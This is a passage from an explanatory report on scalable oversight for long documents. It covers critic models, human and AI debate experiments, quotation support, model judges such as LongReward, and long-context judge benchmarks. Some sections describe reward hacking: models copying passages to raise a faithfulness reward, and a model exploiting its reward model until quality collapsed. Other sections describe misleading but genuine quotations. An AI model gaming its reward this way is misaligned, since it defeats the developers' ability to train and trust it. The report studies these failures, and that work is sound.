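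McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best preference data. To find out, they would have had to collect separate data and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

The right balance depends on how well raters reject invented flaws. Suppose that a share v of the critic's comments are real, and that raters accept a real flaw with probability s and an invented one with probability f. The share of accepted flaws that are real is then

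vs / (vs + (1 − v)f)

If a rater accepts 90% of the comments that identify real flaws (s = 0.9) and 30% of those that don't (f = 0.3), then three quarters of the accepted comments are right when half of all comments are right. When only one comment in five is right, the figure falls to 43%. On a long document, f is likely to be higher, because a rater may need to compare several distant passages to reject a comment.

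The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had marked as flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have lowered their ratings because the critique sounded convincing.

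The programs in the code tests were typically short, and the critic couldn't look through a repository, so it could not have caught, for example, a renamed function that breaks a payment module in another file.

Later studies also found weaknesses in model-written critiques. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one of the researchers examined 25 model critiques of plans for tables comparing scientific papers. Six were too generic to help, and five looked right at first but not on closer inspection. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), academic readers scored model-written critiques of articles lower than model-written abstracts.

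### Debates about a story

When a rater receives only one critique, no one challenges it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two models defend opposing answers and point out each other's errors, and a judge decides which answer is right. The method works if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Several experiments tested this with QuALITY questions, mostly about science fiction stories that take nearly half an hour to read. The judges, who were human in the main experiments, chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

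Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and pick one to three supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the arguments, the quotations and the full story. In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the writers added a reply to each argument and the judges had five minutes.

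In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which software had checked against the text. Most debaters were students from a university debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters.

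Michael, Khan and their colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Judges' access to the story | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 68% to 72% | 72% to 74%, quotations but no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75%, quotations but no arguments |
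| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | 78% | 80%, one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, one adviser; 60%, question only |

The ranges in the first row cover different ways of choosing the wrong option. In the second row, judges could also decline to answer, which they did about 7% of the time. The difference between 72% and 75% in that row was not statistically significant.

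The experiments disagree partly because they had different comparison groups. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have good quotations and some access to the story. Judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time. Quotations improved their accuracy, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve it further.

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave human judges the quotations alone, so their results don't show that the arguments helped. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from two opponents each looking for the best passages.

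*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects a little further, using a model as the judge. On hard questions, the judge's accuracy was 56.7% with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who argued separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the gain therefore came from giving the judge arguments for both answers.

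The debaters' skill mattered too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. In their tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, while a more persuasive single adviser led to less accurate ones.

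Debate also saved a lot of reading. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which takes five minutes to read at the book raters' pace, while a typical story takes about half an hour. The loss of accuracy was modest, since Michael and colleagues estimate that even people who know the story would agree with the official answers about 92.5% of the time. But the stories were about a sixth as long as the supply contract, and Khan and colleagues tested their human judges on only 47 questions.

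Unlike in these questions, both answers in a preference pair may be wrong. Quoting clause 41 helps the model defending summary B, because summary A leaves it out. If both summaries leave it out, quoting it helps neither debater, and the judge may never learn that it exists.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Confirmation bias* (2025) compared assistance methods with open consultancy, in which a strong model argues for the answer it considers right. This is a harder baseline to beat than an adviser who must lie half of the time. In two studies, none of the methods gave human judges an overall advantage over open consultancy. According to the paper, no known published test had shown any method beating a modern model used this way.

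The adviser's accuracy partly explains this null result. If a model is nearly always right, people do well by agreeing with it, and any extra procedure can improve their results only slightly. A developer collecting preference data still needs to identify the cases where the model is wrong, and overall accuracy provides little information about those.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people answer questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. These figures compare the same judges before and after a debate, so they can't show whether asking one good model would have worked as well.

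The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by an average of 6.3% when the weakest model judged, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% when two stronger models did. The paper suggests that strong judges can learn from the conflict, while weak ones find it easier to check an agreed conclusion.

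### True quotations that mislead

Quotations were useful in nearly all of these experiments, and they are also the easiest kind of help to check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that answered questions with a quotation from a web page or a document supplied by the user. Software forced anything marked as a quotation to match the source word for word.

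Raters saw two answers with their quotations, judged whether each answer was plausible and supported, and then chose the better one. They were to mark an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a set that asked for facts, and for 67% in a set that asked for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

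Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false, and that their model sometimes chose misleading evidence even from reliable sources. In the supply contract, an answer that gives the 2030 delivery date and quotes clause 7 exactly would pass as supported, because the rater never sees clause 41. A model trained on preference labels collected this way would learn to quote clause 7 and leave out clause 41.

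Showing more quotations doesn't necessarily solve this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, single human advisers revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges did worse with single advisers. Advisers defending the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time, even though judges could see which quotations were genuine. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser.

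More recent citation checks can have the same weakness. The raters for *DEER*, for example, looked only at the cited source. To find evidence against a claim, someone has to search beyond the citation. A developer could have a second model do this search and return any passage that contradicts or limits the quoted one. For clause 7, a competent model would return clause 41.

### Raters who trust the help too much

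A rater who hasn't read the document has little basis for resisting a good argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims when the listener was unsure. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence alone was poor protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

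The amount of evidence alone can also sway raters. In the one-round debates, each extra quotation made judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

However, raters don't accept everything a model writes. McAleese and colleagues' contractors regularly deleted comments, and in Saunders and colleagues' work, assistance hardly changed the share of criticisms that were valid. A developer can also ask raters how sure they are and drop the less confident judgements. When Khan and colleagues dropped those made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. This filter is imperfect, since judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

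*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 5% and 10%, a false claim survives a single check at most 15% of the time. A developer could estimate both rates by including claims with known errors among those being checked, such as genuine quotations that leave out a qualifying clause.

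### Flaws that the critic also misses

If the model that wrote summary A treated clause 41 as unimportant, a critic built from the same model may well do the same. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to summarise and to criticise, and expected any information the summariser had about a mistake to be available to the critic too. By the same reasoning, the critic would probably miss mistakes that the summariser had no information about.

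These invented numbers show how much it matters whether a critic shares the model's misjudgements. Suppose a model leaves an important clause out of 10% of its summaries, and a critic catches 80% of these gaps. Then 2% of summaries would keep an unnoticed gap. Now suppose the critic misses half of the gaps because it shares the misjudgement that caused them. If it still catches 80% of the others, 6% of summaries would keep an unnoticed gap.

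Using a critic from a different developer may reduce the overlap, although models trained on similar text can have similar weaknesses. A developer can also train a critic on planted flaws that earlier critics missed, as McAleese and colleagues did. They caution that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. A critic could therefore become very good at finding clauses that a contractor deleted on purpose but still miss the ones that a model tends to overlook.

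### Labels that reflect the critic

Critiques can also make raters' errors more alike. If a hundred raters see the same mistaken comment about summary B, many may choose summary A for the same reason, and a majority vote won't correct the error. Raters in the study by Saunders and colleagues edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent ones of its own, which could harm training.

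As a safeguard, developers can show different raters critiques from different models. They can also have people who have read the whole document label a small share of the pairs without help. If the assisted labels differ from these readers' labels mostly on one kind of flaw, developers know what to fix in the critic.

Neither group at OpenAI trained a model on labels that raters made with the help of critiques. Testing whether catching more bugs would lead to a better model was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer by using debate to produce the reward labels, with a judge who sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument. For long documents, the missing experiment is to train two copies of a model, one on assisted labels and one on unassisted, and have people who know the documents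 compare the results.

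## How can a model label preferences on long documents?

With critiques and debates, a person still makes the final choice. A developer can instead prompt a language model, called a model judge, to score or compare answers, and then train on its labels, which are known as AI feedback. Human reading time then no longer limits how many labeled pairs the developer can collect, but the labels may be less accurate than those of someone who knows the document.

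The simplest approach is to give the judge the supply contract, the question and both answers, and ask which answer is better. LongReward, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces this single question with many smaller ones.

### Scoring one answer

The judge in the experiments was GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 on four qualities, and the average of the four scores was the answer's reward.

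| Quality | What the judge reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Question and answer | Whether the answer is relevant and does what the user asked |
| Logical consistency | Question and answer | Whether the answer contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| Faithfulness | Each statement, with five passages of 128 tokens | Whether the passages support the statement |
| Completeness | Question, answer and notes on the whole document | Whether the answer covers the important points |

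For the first two qualities, the judge reads a few scored examples, writes a short analysis and then gives a number.

To score faithfulness, the judge first lists the factual statements in the answer, usually one per sentence. It skips sentences such as "In summary, ..." that add nothing from the document. A search program retrieves the five passages for each statement, and the judge decides whether they support it fully (1 point), partly (half a point) or not at all (0). With n statements that earn a₁ to aₙ points,

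faithfulness = 10 × (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ) / n

If an answer has eight statements and the judge finds five fully supported, two partly supported and one unsupported, the score is 10 × (5 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 7.5.

To score completeness, the judge takes notes on each 4,096-token piece of the document, then reads all the notes together and rates how well the answer covers them. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because models often overlook material in the middle or at the end of a very long text.

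Scoring an answer that contains eight statements about the 40,000-token contract takes 22 requests to the judge: ten to write the notes, eight to check the statements, and four to list the statements and assign the remaining scores. The notes depend only on the contract and the question, so a developer can reuse them for every answer to that question.

Averaging the scores can hide a serious omission. Suppose summary A, which leaves out clause 41, scores 9 for helpfulness, 10 for logic, 10 for faithfulness and 6 for completeness. Summary B includes the clause but has some small errors, and scores 8, 10, 7.5 and 9. A's average is 8.75 and B's is 8.63, so A gets the preferred label even though the judge marked it down for the omission. Scoring three points lower than B on completeness reduces A's average by only 0.75.

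### Training on the best and worst of ten answers

Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and had GLM-4 write a question and an answer for each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B to imitate these answers, along with 76,000 ordinary conversations. Each trained model generated ten answers to every question, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards became a preference pair for DPO.

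GPT-4o scored the models' answers on four sets of long-document tasks by comparing them with reference answers. The Llama model's average score rose from 55.0 to 59.9, and the GLM model's rose from 56.6 to 62.1.

The gains varied by task. More than half of the Llama model's improvement came from questions about several documents, where its score rose from 44.5 to 55.8. On summarisation, the task most like summarising a contract, the two models gained 3.6 and 6.4 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions on pairs chosen by an ordinary reward model that was given only the question and the answers, and these gained 3.1 and 6.1 points on summarisation. Using a judge that had the document therefore added only 0.5 and 0.3 points.

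The trained models also wrote longer answers. In a separate check on 260 questions, their answers contained about 50% more facts than before training, and the share of supported facts rose from 91.9% to 92.9% for Llama and from 91.4% to 93.6% for GLM. Because each answer contained more facts, the number of unsupported facts per answer still rose, from 1.8 to 2.3 for Llama and from 1.6 to 1.8 for GLM.

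Two of the researchers compared the Llama model's answers before and after DPO on the 50 questions of LongBench-Chat, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on 27 questions and the starting model on 4, a difference too large to be chance, and called the other 19 ties. However, they followed the same scoring principles as the judge, so the result mainly confirms that training moved the model towards those principles. On completeness alone, the trained model won 13 times and lost 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

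### Short, long and mixed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also compared long pairs chosen by LongReward with short pairs chosen by an ordinary reward model. In the table, LongBench is the average of the other three sets of tasks, whose documents average roughly 9,000 to 10,000 words. The LongBench figures in the first row are computed from the published scores.

| Preference pairs | Llama, LongBench-Chat | Llama, LongBench | GLM, LongBench-Chat | GLM, LongBench |
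|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.8 | 50.1 | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| Short | 70.6 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 56.3 |
| Long | 72.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Short and long | 73.0 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 58.7 |

Training on short pairs alone produced about 80% of the LongBench gain that long pairs produced for Llama, and about 40% for GLM. This supports the view that much of what models learn from short preferences carries over to long documents. Long pairs still did better in all four columns, which suggests that they add something. The comparison isn't clean, because the long and short pairs also differed in their prompts and in how they were labelled.

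Mixing long and short pairs gave the best result in three of the four columns. On MT-Bench, a test of short instructions, the mix did about as well as short pairs alone, so a developer has little reason to use only one kind.

### How often the labels agree with people

To test the labels directly, Zhang and colleagues rated answers from the Llama starting model by hand and formed 464 pairs from the ratings. LongReward picked the answer that people preferred in 66.2% of pairs, compared with 58.3% for the reward model that was not given the document and 57.1% for GLM-4 when it read the document and both answers and chose one.

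The two scores that use the document, faithfulness and completeness, account for LongReward's lead. Removing either one lowered agreement to 57.8%, about the level of the reward model that did not use the document. Removing helpfulness or logic lowered it by only three to four points.

The 464 pairs behind LongReward's figure come from 50 questions, about nine pairs per question, and a judge that misunderstands a document may get several of those nine wrong. If the pairs were independent, the figure's standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of 61.9% to 70.5%. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.1, an illustrative value, the 464 pairs would provide only as much information as about 254 independent ones. The interval would then widen to between 60% and 72%, and the lead of 7.9 points over the ordinary reward model would be slightly less than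 two standard errors.

People's ratings also contain mistakes, which lower the measured agreement. If the raters judged 90% of the pairs correctly and their errors were unrelated to LongReward's, 66.2% agreement would mean that LongReward judged about 70% of the pairs correctly.

The poor result for direct comparison may not apply to newer models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in training on ordinary conversations, comparing two answers worked better than scoring each one separately. The separate scores for a group of answers covered only about a quarter of the available range, too little to distinguish them well. Scores for long-document answers can also bunch together. In *LongCrafter*, a judge using LongReward's four qualities gave one set of training answers averages between 3.88 and 3.94 out of 4.

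Splitting up the judgement may therefore have helped GLM-4 mainly by reducing how much it had to read at once. Newer judges can still struggle with long text, and *LongRM* found in 2025 that even leading models did.

### What a wrong label costs

If random errors reverse a fraction e of a judge's labels, the average margin in favour of the better answer falls to 1 − 2e times its original size, as it does when human raters make random mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same factor for DPO.

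The random variation between labels doesn't shrink with the signal, so the developer has to average over more of them. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of labels, and the number needed therefore rises by

1 / (1 − 2e)²

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds a loss in performance that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), which gives the same result when converted into a number of labels. If people's ratings are treated as correct, the formula gives these figures for the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested.

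| Source of the label | Agreement with people | 1 − 2e | Labels needed to replace one error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongReward | 66.2% | 0.324 | 9.5 |
| Reward model without the document | 58.3% | 0.166 | 36 |
| Direct comparison by GLM-4 | 57.1% | 0.142 | 50 |

Near 50% accuracy, a small difference in accuracy greatly changes the corresponding number of labels. Even across the narrower interval for LongReward, the number falls from 18 labels at 61.9% accuracy to 6 at 70.5%.

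LongReward could still be useful at this rate. Ten thousand of its pairs would be about as useful as 1,050 error-free ones. People would need about 2,900 hours just to read 1,050 documents once if each were as long as the supply contract.

The labels used in training may also be correct more than 66.2% of the time, because they compare the highest- and lowest-reward answers of ten, and a large gap in reward is less likely to arise by chance. Suppose that quality and reward both follow a bell curve, that the judge's errors are random, and that the 464 pairs are typical of any two answers. Then the highest-reward answer would be better than the lowest-reward one about 88% of the time. At that accuracy, fewer than two labels would replace one error-free label.

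*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also suggests that reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors. With 30% of the labels flipped in several preference datasets, the models remained nearly as accurate, though they became less confident. This fits the formula, because a dataset with more pairs than necessary can lose much of its information before accuracy falls.

All these calculations assume random errors, but a single judge's errors are unlikely to be random. If GLM-4 regularly treats notice periods as minor details, it will make the same mistake on thousands of contracts, and more labels will only teach the mistake more reliably. Picking the best and worst of ten answers makes the problem worse, because the answer with the highest reward is often the one that gains most from the judge's bias. GLM-4 also wrote the questions and example answers that the two models learned from,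 so the models may have learned to make some of the same errors before it began judging them.

### Evidence the judge doesn't read

The faithfulness check covers only the passages that the search returns for each statement. For the 2030 delivery date, the search would probably return clause 7 but could easily miss clause 41. If it did, the judge would mark the statement as fully supported.

A search can also miss the passage that supports a true statement. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for small groups, reports a similar problem in an early test of the assistant's faithfulness. The judge received only some of the passages the assistant had read, so it couldn't verify claims that rested on the others. The test found no difference between the full system and a simpler one, on two models and in three separate runs.

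A judge may fail to combine relevant passages even when it has all of them. The judge in *MuninAI* checked each claim against one passage at a time, and most of the claims it marked as unsupported combined several passages rather than being invented. LongReward shows the judge five passages together, which should help, but its instructions allow full support only for statements that are almost the same as part of the text. Suppose summary B says that the supplier can leave on thirty days' notice although a replacement would take six months to find. That sentence combines clause 41 with a distant schedule, and might get only half a point even though it is the most useful sentence in the summary.

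The completeness check avoids some of these problems because it covers the whole contract. The judge would probably note clause 41 when it reaches the right piece, whether or not the answer mentions it. But the judge reads each piece separately. A definition on page 3 that turns "thirty days" into thirty working days may look irrelevant without clause 41, which is on a later page. If the judge leaves the definition out of its notes, it can't recover it in the final step. The layered book summaries by Wu and colleagues lost information for the same reason.

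### Rewards that teach copying

A model can also raise its faithfulness score without becoming more reliable. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that a checking model found supported by a few retrieved passages. The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy it from the passages. On average, the checker rejected the models' own sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set of questions.

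The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The second row is for training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The next two rows add penalties meant to prevent copying or drift from the starting model. The last column gives the score for including the expected short answers.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
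|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

All four methods raised the reward but produced answers that contained less of what the questions asked for. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions or write sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released".

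LongReward uses DPO and rewards completeness, which discourages very short answers. That is probably why its models wrote more facts instead of fewer. Its strict definition of full support could still encourage copying, and Zhang and colleagues mention that long-document models already tend to copy sentences.

To correct the reward, Pham and colleagues gave credit to a sentence only if less than half of it came from copied runs of five or more words, the passages supported it, and the question alone did not. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gained nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate for the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. When human annotators checked 250 questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2%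 before training to 24.8% after.

The corrected reward made models refuse less often, even when the passages contained no answer. It also doesn't address omissions, since every sentence in summary A could pass all three tests.

### Using a stronger judge

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) relied on a stronger judge instead of a more elaborate procedure in *OpenGenAlign*. They drew two answers to each prompt from a pool of 12 models and had OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, compare them. Invented content counted first, then completeness, while length and citations counted less. Each label is the majority of three judgements, and the training set has 33,000 pairs.

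Three annotators with journalism degrees checked the labels by each judging the same 300 pairs. The majority judgment matched o3's label on 81% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. By the formula for random errors, about 2.6 such labels would be needed to replace one error-free label.

The difference between 81% and LongReward's 66.2% doesn't show that o3 would be that much better on a contract. Although the dataset has "long-context" in its title, its inputs are BBC news articles, restaurant listings and a few web passages, and the researchers limited prompts in training to 4,096 tokens, a tenth of the contract's length. The pairs were probably also easier to judge, because their answers came from models of very different ability, while LongReward's came from a single model.

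A reward model trained on the 33,000 pairs agreed with o3 on 85.9% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model. It would agree with the human annotators less often, about 72% of the time if its disagreements with o3 were unrelated to o3's disagreements with the annotators.

Zhang, Song and colleagues then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained model's answers won 87.7% of comparisons, but o3 was again the judge, so the result partly measures how well the model had learned o3's preferences. Questions with known answers provide better evidence. On two sets of such questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model's scores rose from 38.3 to 48.1 and from 14.6 to 26.4.

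For contracts, a model judge may need training in law. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most openly available models and specialised reward models did only slightly better than chance at choosing answers grounded in a given text. Many tended to choose shorter answers, so they did well on conciseness and poorly on completeness. Such a judge would tend to favour summary A if leaving out clause 41 made it shorter. Further training on preference pairs, including legal ones, improved most results.

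### Letting a reference answer stand in for the document

*S2L-RM* starts with a trusted reference answer to the question. A fact-checking program discards answers that differ too much from the reference. A reward model built for short texts then scores the rest, using only the question, the reference and the answer, without the document.

With this method, the length of the contract no longer affects the reward model. If a lawyer has written a reference summary that includes clause 41, the reward model can compare summary A with it and detect that the clause is missing. But a person or model still has to write the reference, and if the reference omits clause 41, a summary that includes the clause may look factually wrong. The results are preliminary, and the method is best suited to questions with one good answer, whereas two sound summaries of a contract can differ in many ways.

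*LongSumEval* (2026) uses questions and answers instead of a reference to test what a summary covers and whether it is consistent with the document. Across seven datasets, its coverage scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of up to 0.738. If there are no ties, that means it orders about 87% of pairs the same way people do. This is the best result, not the average, so it isn't directly comparable to LongReward's 66.2%, but it does suggest that automatic scoring can detect omissions. The system also turns the gaps it finds into instructions for revising the summary, which are more useful to a developer than a single score.

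### Keeping the judge in line with people

A judge that agrees with people at the start may stop agreeing as the model changes, because training favours whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In its work on conversations, Reflection AI saw quality, as measured by a separate judge, rise early in the first version of the training and then collapse as the model learned to exploit its reward model.

The company's main safeguard was fresh human data. Every two weeks, annotators compared pairs of new answers to 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair, and the researchers used the results to adjust the judges. Annotators cared most about coverage when the model was weak, but gave more weight to whether an answer stayed focused as the model improved. After several revisions, the separate judge predicted that the finished model would beat a competing one 56.5% of the time, and human raters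 preferred it 56.3% of the time.

Long documents make this safeguard time-consuming. If 250 prompts each came with a 60-page contract, and five people read every contract, one round would take about 3,500 hours of reading. A developer could ask fewer people or run fewer rounds, but would take longer to notice that the judge had gone wrong.

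## How reliable are reward models and model judges on long text?

Developers can check a judge with less reading by using a published benchmark that has already tested judges on long text. LongReward's 66.2% agreement with people came from one judge and 50 questions, while newer benchmarks cover many judges and hundreds of tasks. How informative these benchmarks are depends on where their "correct" labels come from.

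### A benchmark for long inputs

In October 2025, *LongRM* introduced Long-RewardBench, which has 1,000 pairs of answers and 900 sets of two to four answers for a judge to rank. The inputs run up to 128,000 tokens, and the tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and working with code.

In half of the pairs, the two answers come from different models. In the other half, one model wrote both, but its input for one answer was damaged to make that answer worse. For example, 4,000 to 32,000 tokens were cut from the document, or thousands of tokens of distracting text were inserted. In every pair, the answer with the better score on an automatic metric counted as the better one.

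For summaries the metric was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference text. Suppose a reference summary of the supply contract and two other summaries, A and B, each have 200 words, and ten words of the reference are about clause 41. Summary A omits the clause but shares a sequence of 110 words with the reference. Summary B reports the clause in its own words and shares a sequence of only 90. A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so the "correct" label is A.

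The preferred answer typically scored 40% to 80% higher than the other, so many of the labels are plausible. But a benchmark with such large gaps is a weak test of whether a judge can distinguish two good summaries that differ by one clause.

### Four judges below 50%

The researchers first tested four judges on questions about a single document and on reasoning over artificial long texts, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Most judges did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, and the best was right nearly every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens.

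A judge that guesses between two answers is right about half the time, so poor judgement alone can't explain a score of zero. In the study, judges often ignored the required output format on long inputs, and a judge that gives no usable verdict gets no credit. Some verdicts also contradicted the judge's own explanation. A developer can fix a format problem with a better prompt or a little training, without making the judge better at reading.

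The paper's results across all seven tasks also don't support a general limit at 4,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge got right, for some of the judges.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Selene-Mini (8B) | 58.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
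| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 |

The first three judges were among the four in the earlier test, and here all three scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the longest inputs. But the mix of tasks changes with length, and the benchmark has no citation or safety examples at 128,000 tokens, so the comparisons at that length may be easier.

### A training recipe and its narrow lead

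To improve such judges, *LongRM* trains them in two stages. In the first, a model picks out the passages that matter for judging an answer, and a strong model writes its verdict from those passages alone. The researchers then put the discarded text back until the input reaches its full length, and train the judge to give the same verdict on this longer version.

This gives more reliable labels if the selection is right. If it leaves out clause 41, which contradicts the 2030 delivery date, the clause is later added back with the other discarded text, and the judge learns to approve the date even when its input includes the clause.

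In the second stage, several models score each answer separately and explain their scores. A majority vote decides which answer is better. The researchers then use a variant of DPO to train the judge to prefer explanations that fit this verdict over those that don't.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 31.3 to 43.9. Without this training, Qwen2.5-72B scored 42.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9. Random guessing would score 37.5, according to the paper. With 1,900 examples, each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so Qwen3-8B's lead over Qwen2.5-72B could easily be luck.

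The paper's figure for chance is also doubtful. An appendix defines the ranking score as the share of answers that a judge puts in the right position, so guessing would earn 50% with two answers, 33.3% with three and 25% with four. The paper instead gives 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the chances of getting the whole order right. If the researchers used the appendix formula, guessing would score 43.4 over the whole benchmark, almost the same as the trained judge.

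The trained judge's results fit the appendix formula better. It scored 38.3% with two answers, 20.1% with three and 17.6% with four. If these scores measured how often it got the whole order right, the judge would be less accurate than guessing with two answers but about four times as accurate as guessing with four, which is hard to believe.

On pairs alone, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 65.5% across the length ranges, against 62.1% for the trained Qwen3-8B. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, did better still. Weighting its results by the number of pairs in each task gives about 72% on pairs, both before and after this training. Its average on the full benchmark before training was 50.1. It outputs only a number, so it can't get the format wrong, which probably explains part of its lead on pairs.

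### Newer judges on the same benchmark

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 243 of the pairs, with inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right on 82.7% of them when it reasoned before answering and on 81.3% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%. The study also covered decision models, which output probabilities for fixed options without writing text. The best of these, including one called Jev, reached 70.8%.

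These results supersede the finding that strong judges do no better than chance once the input reaches 4,000 tokens. On the subset that Subramanian breaks down by length, GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 83.1% at 4,000 tokens and 80.5% at 32,000. The evidence for longer inputs is limited because the sample has only 17 pairs at 64,000 tokens and none at 128,000. Subramanian also left out the ranking task.

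The retest doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better reading. It included none of the 2025 judges, and its judges gave only a verdict and a probability, which is an easier format to follow than a verdict with an explanation. It also kept the original labels. If a random 10% of those labels are wrong, the true accuracy of GPT-5.6 without reasoning is about 89%, but it could be below the measured 81.3% if the judge shares a bias with the metric.

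Unanswered items can distort a score substantially. The decision model d1-ultra scored 45.9%, worse than guessing, because the 92 of 243 inputs it rejected as too long were counted as wrong. It got 73.8% of the others right.

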